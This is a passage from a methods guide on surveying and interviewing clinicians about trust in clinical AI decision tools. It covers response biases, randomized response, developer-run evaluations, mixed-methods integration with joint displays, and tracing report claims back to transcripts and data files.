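Staff may also fear the consequences of answering honestly. A nurse may worry that admitting to ignoring alerts will be held against her in an inquiry, or that criticising a manager's favourite project will affect her shifts. A promise of anonymity helps only if it is true. The Dutch survey recorded usernames and asked for age, sex and experience, and only one of the 31 assistants who replied said he was male. A breakdown by role and sex would have revealed his answers to anyone who knew the practices.

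An outside body can collect the answers, keep the names and give managers only totals for groups of, for example, ten or more. Answers can then still be matched to the usage log, which a fully anonymous survey would not allow. But staff may not trust this arrangement, and anonymity does not remove people's wish to think well of themselves.

For the most sensitive questions, researchers can use chance to protect each respondent. Suppose a hospital asks sixty nurses whether they have ever silenced an alert without looking at the patient. Each nurse privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers yes whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether an individual yes is true, but if 36 of the 60 (60%) say yes, the share who have silenced an alert this way is about (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 20%.

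The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With sixty nurses, the 95% interval around that 20% runs from 0% to about 45%, compared with roughly 10% to 30% if they had all answered a direct question honestly. Some nurses will also find the procedure strange, or conclude from it that the question must be dangerous. According to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, common remedies for this bias can fail because they confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

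### When the developer runs the evaluation

Developers often evaluate their own tools, because they have access to the users and a reason to pay for the work. Two of the researchers on the Dutch survey, Herter and Khuc, had worked for Pacmed, which built the software, and Herter had been a director. They also revised the questions and extracted the themes from the open comments. Health insurers paid for part of the research.

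Herter and colleagues disclose all this, and they report many unfavourable results, such as complaints about extra work. The arrangement did not prevent criticism, but it could still have affected which questions went into the survey and how freely people answered them. Herter and colleagues note with some concern that users asked almost nothing about the manufacturer's possible conflicts of interest.

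Google employees built AMIE and helped write the study of it. The eight physicians who rated the quality of its conversations were also co-authors, and their ratings tended to be more favourable than the patients' on the criteria both groups used. This doesn't prove bias, because physicians and patients may look for different things in a conversation. An organisation deciding whether to buy the system would still want ratings from physicians who had no part in the project.

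*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) provides the clearest evidence that people flatter interviewers. The study interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, some of them auto rickshaw drivers and the rest students at an elite science institute. Each man watched the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones. The interviewer said that she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones "uses my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

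Of the 200 men who saw two identical clips, 103 preferred the one on the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 said they looked the same. If the 41 were guessing and another 41 picked hers by guessing, then about 62 men, or 31%, chose her phone because it was hers.

In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one of the two clips visibly worse by cutting its resolution to about a fifth in each direction and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer did not say that either player was hers, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse clip. Many more preferred it when she said it used her player.

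| Participants and interviewer (50 men each) | Identical clips: preferred hers / the other / said same | Her clip worse: preferred hers / the other / said same |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 / 7 / 8 | 27 / 19 / 4 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 / 9 / 22 | 18 / 29 / 3 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 38 / 2 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 / 14 / 12 | no interviews |

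More than half of the drivers told the foreign interviewer that they preferred the obviously worse clip. Dell and colleagues attribute the difference between the interviewers' results to social status, since the foreigner was a white graduate student who needed a translator. The difference was statistically significant when one clip was degraded, but not when the clips were identical.

The interviewer's script presented the player as both hers and new, and either description could have influenced the drivers. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) tested the word "new" by itself. In the study, 48 people compared pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots that worked identically but carried the labels "old" and "new". Up to 77% preferred the version labelled "new", although the label improved their performance only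 modestly. Part of the effect in Bangalore may come from novelty, but novelty can't explain why the drivers responded more to the foreign interviewer, because both interviewers used the same words.

Unlike the men who watched a clip for 21 seconds, nurses rating a ward score know the tool from months of work and have something to lose if a bad one stays. But they may also meet the developer's staff every week and not want to offend them. The students are probably more like the nurses than those men are, and a fifth of the students still preferred the worse clip.

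An independent interviewer who does not praise the tool or call it new removes the most obvious pressure on respondents. They will still guess what the study is for, and Dell and colleagues conclude that researchers can reduce the cues that reveal its purpose but never eliminate them. Using an outsider can also make answers less honest. Dell and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers they didn't know because they suspected the interviewers' motives.

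Dell and colleagues also cite a suggestion to ask about events and behaviour instead of opinions. Asking a nurse about the last alert, as interviewers ask about recalled cases, leaves less room for a merely polite answer.

### Agreement, labels and leading statements

The habit of agreeing with most statements inflates simple percentages as well as correlations. Suppose half of the nurses trust the ward score and 15% agree with any statement. Then 0.85 × 50% + 15%, or 57.5%, would agree with "I trust the score", and the same share would agree with "I do not trust the score".

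A hospital can detect agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by giving a random half of its nurses the statement "I trust the algorithm" and the other half "I don't trust the algorithm." If 65% agree with the first and 50% with the second, the shares add up to 115% instead of 100%. About 15% therefore agreed regardless of content, and subtracting them lowers the estimate of trust from 65% to 50%. The method needs many respondents, because with thirty nurses in each half, each share could be off by 18 points through chance alone. Some people also misread negative statements, which can be mistaken for agreement bias.

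Replacing statements with questions is a simpler way to avoid respondents' tendency to agree. A nurse who is asked how often she trusts the score, and can answer "never", "sometimes", "usually" or "always", has no statement to agree with, although she may still pick the most flattering option.

The name of the tool also affects answers. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) varied the term for an automated system that makes decisions about people at work. When the system evaluated workers, participants' trust in it averaged 2.50 if it was called "artificial intelligence" and 0.56 points more if it was called an "algorithm". When the system assigned work, trust was about 0.2 points lower for "algorithm". These effects run in opposite directions and are only just statistically significant, so they don't establish which word generally produces more trust, but they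 are a good reason not to compare a survey about "AI" with one about "algorithms". Using the name that staff use on the ward avoids most of this problem, though staff may attach different ideas to that name too.

Leading statements are a more serious fault because they suggest the answer. In *How Can Explainable AI Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues (2026) asked 30 medical students to rate statements from 1 to 5, including "I trust AI more with explanations" and "Clearer explanation increases trust". The first averaged 4.47, and they conclude that explanations raise trust.

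Nearly all of the study's fifteen attitude statements favour AI or its explanations. To disagree, a student would have had to say that she prefers unexplained machines. The researchers recruited students by convenience and through other participants, and they interviewed only one expert. They also list an "expected" answer for each question beside the most common real one. Some of their numbers conflict. In one table, 24 of the 30 students gave the top rating to the statement that explanations help them understand. No one rated it below 3, so the average must be at least 4.6, but another table gives 4.07.

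A pretest can catch some leading statements if the researcher asks a few sceptics whether the options given let them express their view. Neutral wording would not fix "I trust AI more with explanations", however, because students would still have to report something they cannot observe.

### Asking people how their attitude changed

To answer that statement properly, a student would have to compare her trust in an AI that explains itself with her trust in the same AI without explanations, but Seitenov and colleagues showed their students neither version. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) studied similar questions, which ask whether some information made people more or less supportive of a policy or a politician. They found that people often report the level of their attitude instead of the change in it.

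Suppose a hospital asks its nurses whether a training session made them trust the ward score more or less. One nurse rated her trust at 6 out of 7 both before and after the session. She answers "much more" because she trusts the score a lot. Another nurse's rating went from 1 to 2. She answers "less" because she still doesn't trust it. The training raised only the second nurse's trust, but the survey records a large increase for the first and a decrease for the second.

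In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues asked clinicians whether the AI chat may have changed what they did during the visit. Clinicians answered "definitely" or "probably" in 57% of the 44 surveys. They could not see how the same visit would have gone without the chat, and a clinician who found the summary helpful might well have said yes for that reason alone.

Graham and Coppock recommend the "counterfactual format." The researcher asks how much the nurse trusts the score now, then how much she would trust it if she had not had the training, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The results for the nurses in the example would be 0 and +1. Direct questions about change get the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this format does. An *Errata* note corrects four small mistakes in the paper and confirms this main finding.

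The format separates the level of trust from the change in it, but the nurse still has to imagine what she would have thought before the training. If she believes that training ought to increase trust, she may lower her imagined earlier rating to fit. Asking her before and after the training would record both ratings at the time, although other events in between could also affect her trust, such as a well-publicised mistake by the tool.

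### A randomised comparison

Researchers can avoid asking about change altogether by giving different people different information at random. *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* (2025) describes such an experiment among psychiatric staff in the Central Denmark Region. Of the 2,838 people invited, 780 completed it, and chance decided which of three groups each person joined:

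- The intervention group read about clinical decisions supported by a machine learning model.
- The active control group read about the ordinary decision process without such a model.
- The blank control group read nothing.

Everyone then answered the same questions on trust and distrust in decision support systems based on machine learning. The researchers scored the two separately.

| Difference between the intervention group and | Trust (95% interval) | Distrust (95% interval) |
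|---|---|---|
| Active control group | +5% (2% to 9%) | −4% (−7% to −1%) |
| Blank control group | +5% (2% to 11%) | −3% (−6% to −1%) |

The study included an active control group because reading anything about careful psychiatric work might make staff more trusting. The intervention group differed from both control groups by about the same amount, so the information about machine learning seems to have caused the difference.

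Nobody in the experiment had to explain their own attitude. People who agree with everything and people who want to seem modern should be about equally common in all three groups, so their habits shift every average by a similar amount and largely cancel out when the researchers subtract one average from another. The Kazakh students' ratings had no similar comparison to cancel out these habits.

The students agreed almost unanimously that explanations increase their trust, whereas the Danish staff's trust rose by about 5% after they read about machine learning. The studies don't contradict each other, since general information about a kind of system differs from an explanation of a particular result. But if the Danish staff had simply been asked whether information would make them trust such systems more, many would probably have said yes, without showing how small the effect was.

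Even with random assignment, staff who had just read a text about machine learning in psychiatry might have guessed that their employer favoured it and answered accordingly. The active control text could not reveal this effect, because it described decisions made without machine learning. A fourth group that read an equally long text about the technology's drawbacks would have helped, since any rise in trust in that group would suggest that respondents were being polite.

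Non-response is also a problem, because only 27% of those invited finished the survey and the effect may differ among people unwilling to spend ten minutes on the subject. If more people dropped out of the groups that had to read a text, the groups would no longer be fully comparable.

Staff also answered soon after reading the material, and the questions were about such systems in general. To find out whether a leaflet about its own ward score is effective, a hospital would have to ask staff about that score, and ask again some months later.

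## Combining survey and interview results

A hospital that surveys sixty nurses about the ward score and interviews twelve of them must interpret the percentages and transcripts together. In a mixed-methods study, researchers collect both numerical and verbal data and draw joint conclusions from them. *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs* (Fetters, Curry and Creswell, 2013) describes three basic designs, which differ in the order of the steps and in what each step contributes to the next.

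### Three basic designs

In an exploratory sequential design, the researcher first interviews nurses to learn what matters to them and how they talk about it, then writes survey items based on their answers. If several nurses on the invented ward mention alerts that go off every night for lung patients, the survey can ask all sixty how often this happens to them. But a problem that no interviewee mentions will probably be left out of the survey.

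In an explanatory sequential design, researchers run a survey first and then use interviews to explain its results. The survey results help them decide whom to interview and what to ask. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl, 2010) describes a study of a new emergency service for heart patients, in which researchers surveyed 595 patients and then interviewed 17 who were dissatisfied with their aftercare. A hospital could likewise interview the nurses who scored high on both trust and distrust, if the survey was not fully anonymous.

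In a convergent design, researchers run the survey and the interviews during the same period, analyse them separately and then compare the results. Fetters and colleagues advise planning parallel questions for both, since there is little to compare if the survey covers trust and the interviews cover training. This is usually the quickest design, but researchers who discover a conflict at the end may have no time or money left to ask participants about it.

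### Breast cancer clinicians: interviews, then a survey

Dozens of models predict how breast cancer patients will fare, for example with and without chemotherapy, but clinicians use only a few of them. To find out why, Binuya, Linn and colleagues (*Bridging the Gap*, 2025) interviewed 16 Dutch clinicians familiar with such models. They identified eight factors in the coded transcripts: accessibility, cost, understandability, accuracy, whether a model helps with a treatment decision, whether it reflects current practice, acceptance by colleagues, and help in explaining risks to patients. They then turned the parts of each factor into survey items, which 146 clinicians rated from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important).

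For example, interviewees complained that insurers had stopped paying for MammaPrint, a genetic test of the tumour that some of them wanted models to include, and one thought most hospitals could not afford it. The survey therefore included an item on whether the tests a model needs are reimbursable. Its median rating was 10 in general hospitals and 8 in academic ones. The interviews could hardly have shown this difference, because only three of the 16 interviewees worked in general hospitals.

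The table gives some of the ratings by the 137 respondents who used prediction models.

| What clinicians rated | Median | Middle half of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Available online | 9 | 8–10 |
| Free to use | 9 | 8–10 |
| Developed from reliable data | 9 | 8–10 |
| Separates high-risk from low-risk patients well | 8 | 7–8 |
| Predicted risks match what happens to patients | 8 | 7–8 |
| Agrees with the clinician's gut feeling | 7 | 5–8 |
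| Built into the electronic patient record | 6 | 3–8 |

Binuya and colleagues conclude that practical factors such as access and cost outweigh methodological rigour. The ratings support this only weakly, because reliable data scored as high as online access and the statistical measures of accuracy scored only one point lower. Clinicians rated each item separately, so they could call almost everything important. Asking them to choose between a free model with weak evidence and a costly one with strong evidence would show which they would give up. Also, 93% of these users knew PREDICT, a free online calculator, and may partly have been describing the tool they already had.

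The ratings for the patient record are more informative. Interviewees disagreed about whether hospitals should build models into it. One preferred to enter the figures by hand "because I can play with it", and another feared that staff would treat a number in the record as the truth. The wide spread of ratings suggests that the larger group also disagreed, although the median of 6 alone would look like mild indifference.

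Binuya and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had missed a factor by asking survey respondents for any other criteria. About 65% had none, and the rest named things the survey already covered. This suggests that the interviews missed little that matters to people who use models. But only nine non-users replied, and they are the most likely to know of obstacles that users never encountered.

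Researchers can also weigh factors from interviews by testing whether they are linked to outcomes, instead of asking staff to rate their importance. Fetters and colleagues describe a study of heart attack care in American hospitals. Its researchers interviewed 158 staff at 11 hospitals with very high or very low death rates, wrote a 68-item survey from the interviews, and got replies from 537 hospitals. Death rates were 0.84 percentage points lower where clinicians were encouraged to solve problems creatively. This is a correlation, and something else about those hospitals may explain it.

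### Acute care clinicians: both at once

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, used a convergent design at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. In early 2025, 57 clinicians, most from intensive care units and emergency departments, completed a survey. Eleven clinicians (six nurses, three physicians and two advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners) gave 30- to 45-minute interviews.

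In the survey, 43 of the 57 respondents (75%) said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient. The share fell to 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The same people answered all four questions, so differences between respondents cannot explain the drop. At least 18 of them said they would trust AI for the stable patient but not for the one in intensive care. However, 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice, so they were predicting their own trust.

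The interviewees compared mock alerts taken from a trial at Emory, in which an algorithm suggests a different intravenous fluid for some patients with infections. Several of the researchers work on that trial. Five interviewees, all physicians or advanced practice providers, also talked through an invented case of septic shock and said where they would welcome AI advice.

### A joint display

A joint display is a table that sets survey results beside interview findings on the same question. For each row, the researcher enters the survey result and the number of people it is based on, then what the interviewees said, including any who disagreed, and only then decides how the two are related. The Emory results give six rows when entered this way.

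| Subject | Survey (57 people) | Interviews (11 people) | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and severity of illness | 75% would trust AI for stable patients, 44% in intensive care | In the sepsis case, five people doubted AI for routine decisions and were more open to it for complex ones | Possible contradiction |
| Training | 12 of 22 AI users named insufficient training as a barrier | Past systems arrived without explanation; people want trained colleagues, not online courses | Interviews add reasons |
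| Design of alerts | Not asked | 10 wanted to accept or reject a change themselves; 8 preferred an alert that does not mention AI | Interviews only |
| Reliability | 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights | Doubts centred on errors in the data | Interviews add reasons |
| Explanations | All rated transparency important or very important | 7 preferred an alert with the reasons and a link to the study | Agreement |
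| Role of AI | 54% called it "helpful but supplementary" | "An extra set of eyes" that leaves the decision to people | Agreement |

Darla and colleagues published their own display, in which they label no row a contradiction. For trust and severity, they pair the survey figures with a nurse's remark, "I only trust AI 50%", and say the two agree. But the remark is not about how ill a patient is, and their display leaves out the sepsis case.

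When the interviewees talked about training, they were mostly remembering how the hospital introduced electronic records. Their accounts make it plausible that staff would resent an AI tool introduced the same way, but they do not show that a similar introduction is why the 12 AI users felt badly trained.

Darla and colleagues entered preferences about alert design as survey results and reported that they agreed strongly with the interviews. Both came from the same conversations with the same eleven people, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. Darla and colleagues also argue that a survey alone could not have captured the weariness with the label "AI". One more survey question could have captured it, but the researchers learned from the interviews that the question was worth asking. A later survey could put it to everyone.

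The row on reliability is the most useful to a hospital. An emergency physician complained of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", which suggests checking sensors and record-keeping before blaming the algorithm. It is unknown whether the same worry explains the other survey respondents' doubts.

The two rows showing agreement also deserve some caution. Fetters and colleagues hold that results are more credible when both kinds of data lead to the same conclusion, which is true if the two have different weaknesses. Here, both the survey and the interviews drew volunteers from the same hospital group and relied on self-report. If people who like AI were more likely to take part, both would be biased in the same direction and still agree.

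### When the results conflict

Fetters and colleagues name three possible outcomes of comparing survey and interview results: they confirm each other, expand on each other by covering different aspects, or conflict. O'Cathain and colleagues recommend also recording silence, where a finding comes from only one source, as with the design of alerts. They stress that disagreement does not mean something is wrong with the study. A researcher should still check the samples, the wording and the timing before building a theory on the disagreement.

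In the acute care study, nurses were 21% of the survey respondents but took no part in the sepsis case, so it would be fairer to compare the case with the survey answers of physicians and advanced practice providers alone. With only five people, chance could also explain much of the difference. Timing is an unlikely cause, because the survey and the interviews took place within two months.

The wording probably matters most. The survey asked whether clinicians would trust AI for a certain kind of patient, while the sepsis case was about whether they would welcome its advice on a certain decision. Both results would be true if, as may be the case, a physician needs no help with the first bag of fluid, which a protocol prescribes, but wants a second opinion on drugs to raise blood pressure even without trusting it much.

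Darla and colleagues propose, as an idea for future testing, that hospitals introduce AI first for less severely ill patients, where trust is highest. If the physician in this example is typical, this would put the tool where clinicians have the least use for it. A short follow-up survey would test this by asking the same people about both trust and usefulness for each decision.

If the same people took part in both the survey and the interviews, the researcher can compare each person's answers. Suppose that 75% of the sixty nurses on the invented ward say in the survey that they trust the score, but eight of the twelve interviewees express serious doubts. If nine of those twelve ticked "trust" in the survey, the interviewees were typical, and the difference must come from the questions or from something that happened between the survey and the interviews. If only four did, the interviews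 attracted the sceptics.

O'Cathain and colleagues recommend combining survey and interview results in a matrix, with a row for each person or project and a column for each kind of data. In their own study of research teams, interviewees said that a project needed experienced interview researchers to get its interviews published. The matrix included one project that had published its interviews without such researchers and another that had them but had not published, so the team looked for other causes.

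Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006), in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, examined a sharper conflict between survey and interview results, in a trial that did not involve decision tools. Advisers helped 126 people over 60 in Newcastle to claim welfare benefits. Questionnaires on health, anxiety and social support showed almost no effect, while 25 interviews suggested a wide range of positive effects.

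Moffatt and colleagues first looked for faults in both the trial and the interviews. The trial was small, and by the first follow-up some people had not received their money, while the others had had it for only two months on average. The interviewees differed only slightly from the full sample. The researchers then raised funds to ask everyone again after 24 months. Both results held, which makes the short follow-up a less convincing explanation for the disagreement.

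The two halves differed largely because they had measured different things. Interviewees talked about paying bills, staying independent and having peace of mind, which the questionnaires covered poorly or not at all. The two halves agreed on physical health, since interviewees did not expect money to cure their illnesses. All the interviewees viewed the advice favourably, including those who gained nothing from it, so some of the praise may have been politeness.

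Researchers can also follow a question from one set of data to the other and back. O'Cathain and colleagues call this following a thread and give the example of a study of why people see a doctor, with 22 interviews and 911 survey responses. Interviewees said that they held back so as not to waste scarce services. The survey did not support this, because people who thought others misused services were just as likely to seek help themselves. On rereading the transcripts, the researchers noticed that interviewees criticised other people's visits, not their own, and considered worry a good reason to go. They then returned to the survey data and found that worry about the symptoms did predict seeking help. The method can produce new explanations, but every return to the data is another chance to find a match by luck, so researchers should test these explanations on new people.

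### A third source: usage records

When a tool keeps records of its use, researchers can also compare survey and interview answers with those records. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) then compared their answers with 200,000 records of staff sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from February and August 2025.

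The sources roughly matched on everyday tasks. Staff reported using Claude most often to find errors in code and understand existing code, and the records showed a similar mix of tasks. The sources seemed to differ on two other points.

Interviewees consistently said that they kept high-level design for themselves, but the share of recorded sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% in six months. Anthropic suggests that the boundary of what engineers delegate is moving as its models improve, and several interviewees described it that way. But an engineer can ask Claude to criticise a design without delegating the design itself. The figures are also shares of all sessions, so they do not measure the total amount of design work.

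More than half of the respondents said that they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. In an average session, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude needs less oversight. However, engineers may read the finished code afterwards, which a session record would not show, and many told the interviewers that they check Claude's output. Using only the records would therefore have exaggerated how much staff had reduced their oversight, while using only the interviews would have hidden how much the sessions had changed.

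In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic studied its own product with its own staff as respondents. The first question asks for the person's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that respondents may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. It interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. The questionnaire also offers answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so an engineer who can delegate none of their work gives the same answer as one who can delegate a fifth of it.

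Politeness doesn't distort usage records, but these records are not an independent check because Anthropic's own software sorted the sessions and rated their difficulty. The article compares overall patterns rather than matching each person's answers to that person's sessions. In a later survey for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic linked answers to Claude usage data, which makes it possible to see whether people who use Claude differently also think differently about it.

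### Interviews as decoration

In many studies the interviews add nothing to the survey except quotations. A report might state that 70% of nurses find the ward score useful, then quote one nurse who called it "a real help on nights." The quotation makes the percentage more vivid, but readers still don't know why nurses find the score useful or whether other interviewees disagreed. The acute care study uses the nurse's remark about trusting AI 50% in this way. Moffatt and colleagues quote the social scientist Alan Bryman's observation that most researchers rely mainly on one kind of method and use the other to support it.

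O'Cathain and colleagues argue that a mixed-methods study without integration yields no more than two separate studies would. The review *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors* found that integration is still a problem. Every study it covered had some, but the depth varied, and it mostly happened only when the researchers were interpreting their results. Some of the studies gave no reason for combining methods.

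*Beyond integration*, a framework for judging such research, proposes testing whether the combined evidence supports a conclusion that neither part could have supported alone. Binuya and colleagues' item on reimbursement passes this test. They added it to the questionnaire because clinicians had complained about reimbursement, and the ratings then showed that reimbursement mattered most in general hospitals. The acute care row on alert design fails because all of its evidence comes from the interviews.

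Researchers can also follow a reporting guideline. O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl published one in 2008, and the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines for health research, lists it. The *Good Reporting of A Mixed Methods Study (GRAMMS) checklist* has six items, which ask researchers to describe:

- why the question needs a mixed-methods approach;
- the purpose, priority and order of the methods;
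- the sampling, data collection and analysis for each method;
- where and how they integrated the results, and who took part in this;
- any limitation that one method caused for the other;
- any insight that came from combining them.

The item on integration is the hardest to satisfy with a few quotations, because the researchers have to show where they combined the two sets of results. Other researchers can use the items to appraise finished work. For instance, the protocol *Quality of reporting in chiropractic mixed methods research* uses them as a scoring sheet for published studies.

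A completed checklist is weak evidence of quality, however. Darla and colleagues filled in the GRAMMS checklist and still counted the interviewees' preferences as survey results. The items check only whether a report describes its integration, so a reader has to go through the display row by row to judge whether the integration is sound. A good survey also cannot make up for poor interviews, or the reverse, so the reader needs to appraise each part by the standards for its own method before appraising the combination.

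Researchers should plan ahead for comparing survey and interview results. O'Cathain and colleagues warn that the comparison takes additional time and energy after both analyses are finished, and that large teams must decide who will do it. If one person ran the survey and another the interviews, the two should fill in the display together, since each knows what the other's results leave out.

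## Tracing statements to their sources

A joint display sets survey percentages beside interview quotations, and readers need to know where each came from to judge it. Tracing a statement means following it back, step by step, to the interview remarks or survey answers it is based on. This catches errors that a careful reading of the report would miss, because a sentence based on one remark can look the same as one based on forty.

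### An interview claim, link by link

Suppose the hospital interviews twelve nurses about the invented ward score and writes in its report, "Staff felt they had to protect themselves on paper when they overrode the score." Six links connect that sentence to a person. Everything in this table and the next is invented.

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence in the report |
| Theme | *Overriding needs proof* |
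| Code | *Documents to protect herself* |
| Transcript lines | Four passages, including lines 112–114 of one interview |
| Participant code | N04, which stands for one nurse on a list that the researchers keep apart from the transcripts |
| Consent record | N04's signed form, which lets the researchers quote her without her name |

A checker looks up every passage that carries the code.

| Participant and lines | Words |
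|---|---|
| N04, 112–114 | "He was eating his supper, so I didn't ring. I wrote down that I'd been to look, in case anyone asked." |
| N04, 203 | "If it's not in the notes, you weren't there." |
| N04, 241 | "I keep my own record as well, for my own sake." |
| N07, 58–59 | "I write down what I find. You do that for every patient." |

Three of the four passages come from the same nurse. In the fourth, N07 describes ordinary note-keeping and never mentions protecting herself, so the coder applied the code too broadly. The claim therefore rests on one person, and an accurate version would be "One of the twelve nurses described writing notes to protect herself after overriding the score." The hospital may still want to act on that account, or ask all sixty nurses about it in a survey.

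People easily forget the last link, to the participant's consent. If N04 agreed to be interviewed but not quoted, the researchers may draw on her account but not print her words.

Published studies also contain statements that are hard to trace to their sources. Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed clinicians in Jordan and label speakers with codes such as P7. One quotation has no code, so a reader cannot tell whether the speaker appears elsewhere in the article. That speaker is comfortable with AI that flags an abnormal heart tracing but not with AI that chooses a drug. The article also discusses a cardiologist's "metaphor of professional probation", but the quotation printed above that comment, the demand for proof in the hospital's own patients, contains no metaphor. The researchers reviewed their quotations again during revision, so they may have replaced one and left the old comment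 in place. Neither error changes the study's main findings.

### A survey claim, link by link

The same invented report states that "75% of nurses trust the score". Tracing this percentage to its source means finding the exact item, the answers that count as agreement, the number of people who answered, and the data file. The item was "I trust the score for most of my patients." The hospital sent its questionnaire to all 60 nurses, and 48 returned it.

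| Answer | Nurses |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 9 |
| Agree | 18 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 9 |
| Disagree | 6 |
| Strongly disagree | 3 |
| Left blank | 3 |

The 27 nurses who agreed or strongly agreed are 60% of the 45 who answered the item, 56% of the 48 who returned the questionnaire and 45% of the 60 on the ward. To get 75%, somebody must have left out the nine nurses who chose the middle option and divided 27 by 36. That calculation can be useful, but readers will take "75% of nurses" to mean three quarters of the nurses on the ward. The report also dropped the words "for most of my patients", which reflected the nurses' doubts about lung patients.

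The trace ends at the data file, where another person should be able to count the same 27. A common error is to store blank answers as zeros, which in this example would lower the average answer on the five-point scale from 3.53 to 3.31.

A real survey lets readers follow most of this chain. Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, asked sixty people about a proposed tool that would analyse patients' online reviews of doctors and explain its results. They report that 82% expected explanations to increase their trust, counting the top two of five answers, so a reader can work out that this was 49 people. The questionnaire and interview guide are online, but the paper does not provide the participants' answers.

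Their abstract also reports that about 84% considered it important to understand why the tool had classified a review as it did. The paper does not specify which answers this figure includes, and no whole number of the sixty respondents gives 84%, since 50 is 83% and 51 is 85%. Somebody may have skipped the question, or the researchers may have added rounded percentages. The difference is trivial, but readers can notice it only because the paper gives the number of respondents.

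### Records that keep the links together

A codebook lists each code with a definition, a rule for when to apply it and an example. If the invented codebook had defined *documents to protect herself* as "writes a note to defend a decision later; do not use for routine notes", the coder would probably have left N07 out.

An audit trail is the set of records that lets another person follow a conclusion back to the raw data. It includes the transcripts, each dated version of the codebook, and notes on why the researchers merged, split or dropped themes. Abu Assab and colleagues kept such notes and published a diagram linking selected codes to the final themes. For a survey, the audit trail includes the questionnaire as sent, the unedited data file and the commands that produced each percentage.

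Researchers can also tabulate their quotations by participant to see whether a few talkative people dominate. The results text of the Jordanian study contains 30 quotations, 29 of them with participant codes. These 29 come from 15 of the 22 interviewees, and five people supply 16 of them. A clinical pharmacist has the most, with four, which is a modest share. The team was wary of its own pharmacy background and had checked how it spread quotations across people and professions. Articulate people are easier to quote, but a reader who counts quotations instead of people would overestimate how widely staff hold these views.

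Many journals also expect a reporting checklist. COREQ, the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research, is the best known for interviews and focus groups. Tong, Sainsbury and Craig published it in 2007. Its 32 items cover the research team, the study design, and the analysis and findings. Several concern tracing: how many people coded the data, whether the report describes the coding tree, whether participants gave feedback on the findings, and whether each quotation has an identifier such as a participant number. As with the GRAMMS checklist, a completed form is little proof that a report meets every item. Authors usually give the page where they address each item, and Abu Assab and colleagues completed the form but still printed a quotation without a code.

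Returning findings to participants, often called member checking, gives the people quoted a chance to object. Abu Assab and colleagues sent summaries of their themes to eight of the 22 interviewees. They used the comments to refine their wording, and nobody raised concerns about the overall interpretation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. N04 would probably recognise the sentence about staff protecting themselves because it is her own view, so the hospital would learn more by showing it to N07 and the other ten nurses.

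Annotation for Transparent Inquiry (ATI) lets authors attach notes to passages in an online article, so that readers can see the evidence next to the claim. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University developed it with the makers of Hypothesis, a program for annotating web pages. Each note gives the full reference, usually an excerpt from the source, often an explanation of how the excerpt supports the claim, and a link to the source if the author is allowed to share it. A reader who clicked on the invented sentence about protecting oneself could read lines 112–114 of N04's interview and judge the inference directly. However, the author chooses the excerpts, so readers would not learn from ATI that the other eleven nurses had described nothing similar unless the author added this to the note.

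### How public auditors check what people tell them

Auditors of public programmes also have to decide how much weight to give what people tell them. In the United States they follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The revisions named in GAO (2024) concern quality management and financial audits. The rules on interviews and fact-checking are in the chapters on audits of how well a programme works.

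GAO's *Requirements* divides evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial. Testimonial evidence includes interviews, focus groups and questionnaires, so an auditor would classify both the ward's survey and its interviews as testimonial. Auditors must evaluate how objective and credible such evidence is. They generally give more weight to people who can speak freely than to people who may feel intimidated, and more to an unbiased person with direct knowledge than to someone who is biased or has second-hand knowledge. They may also check what people tell them against documents.

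On the invented ward, an auditor who heard N04's story would ask for the patient's notes from that night. Interview researchers seldom do, partly because they have promised not to connect a nurse with a particular event. Many also treat an interview as evidence of how a person sees the work, which cannot be checked against the patient's notes. That is reasonable for a claim about what nurses feel, but less so for a claim that nurses write such notes.

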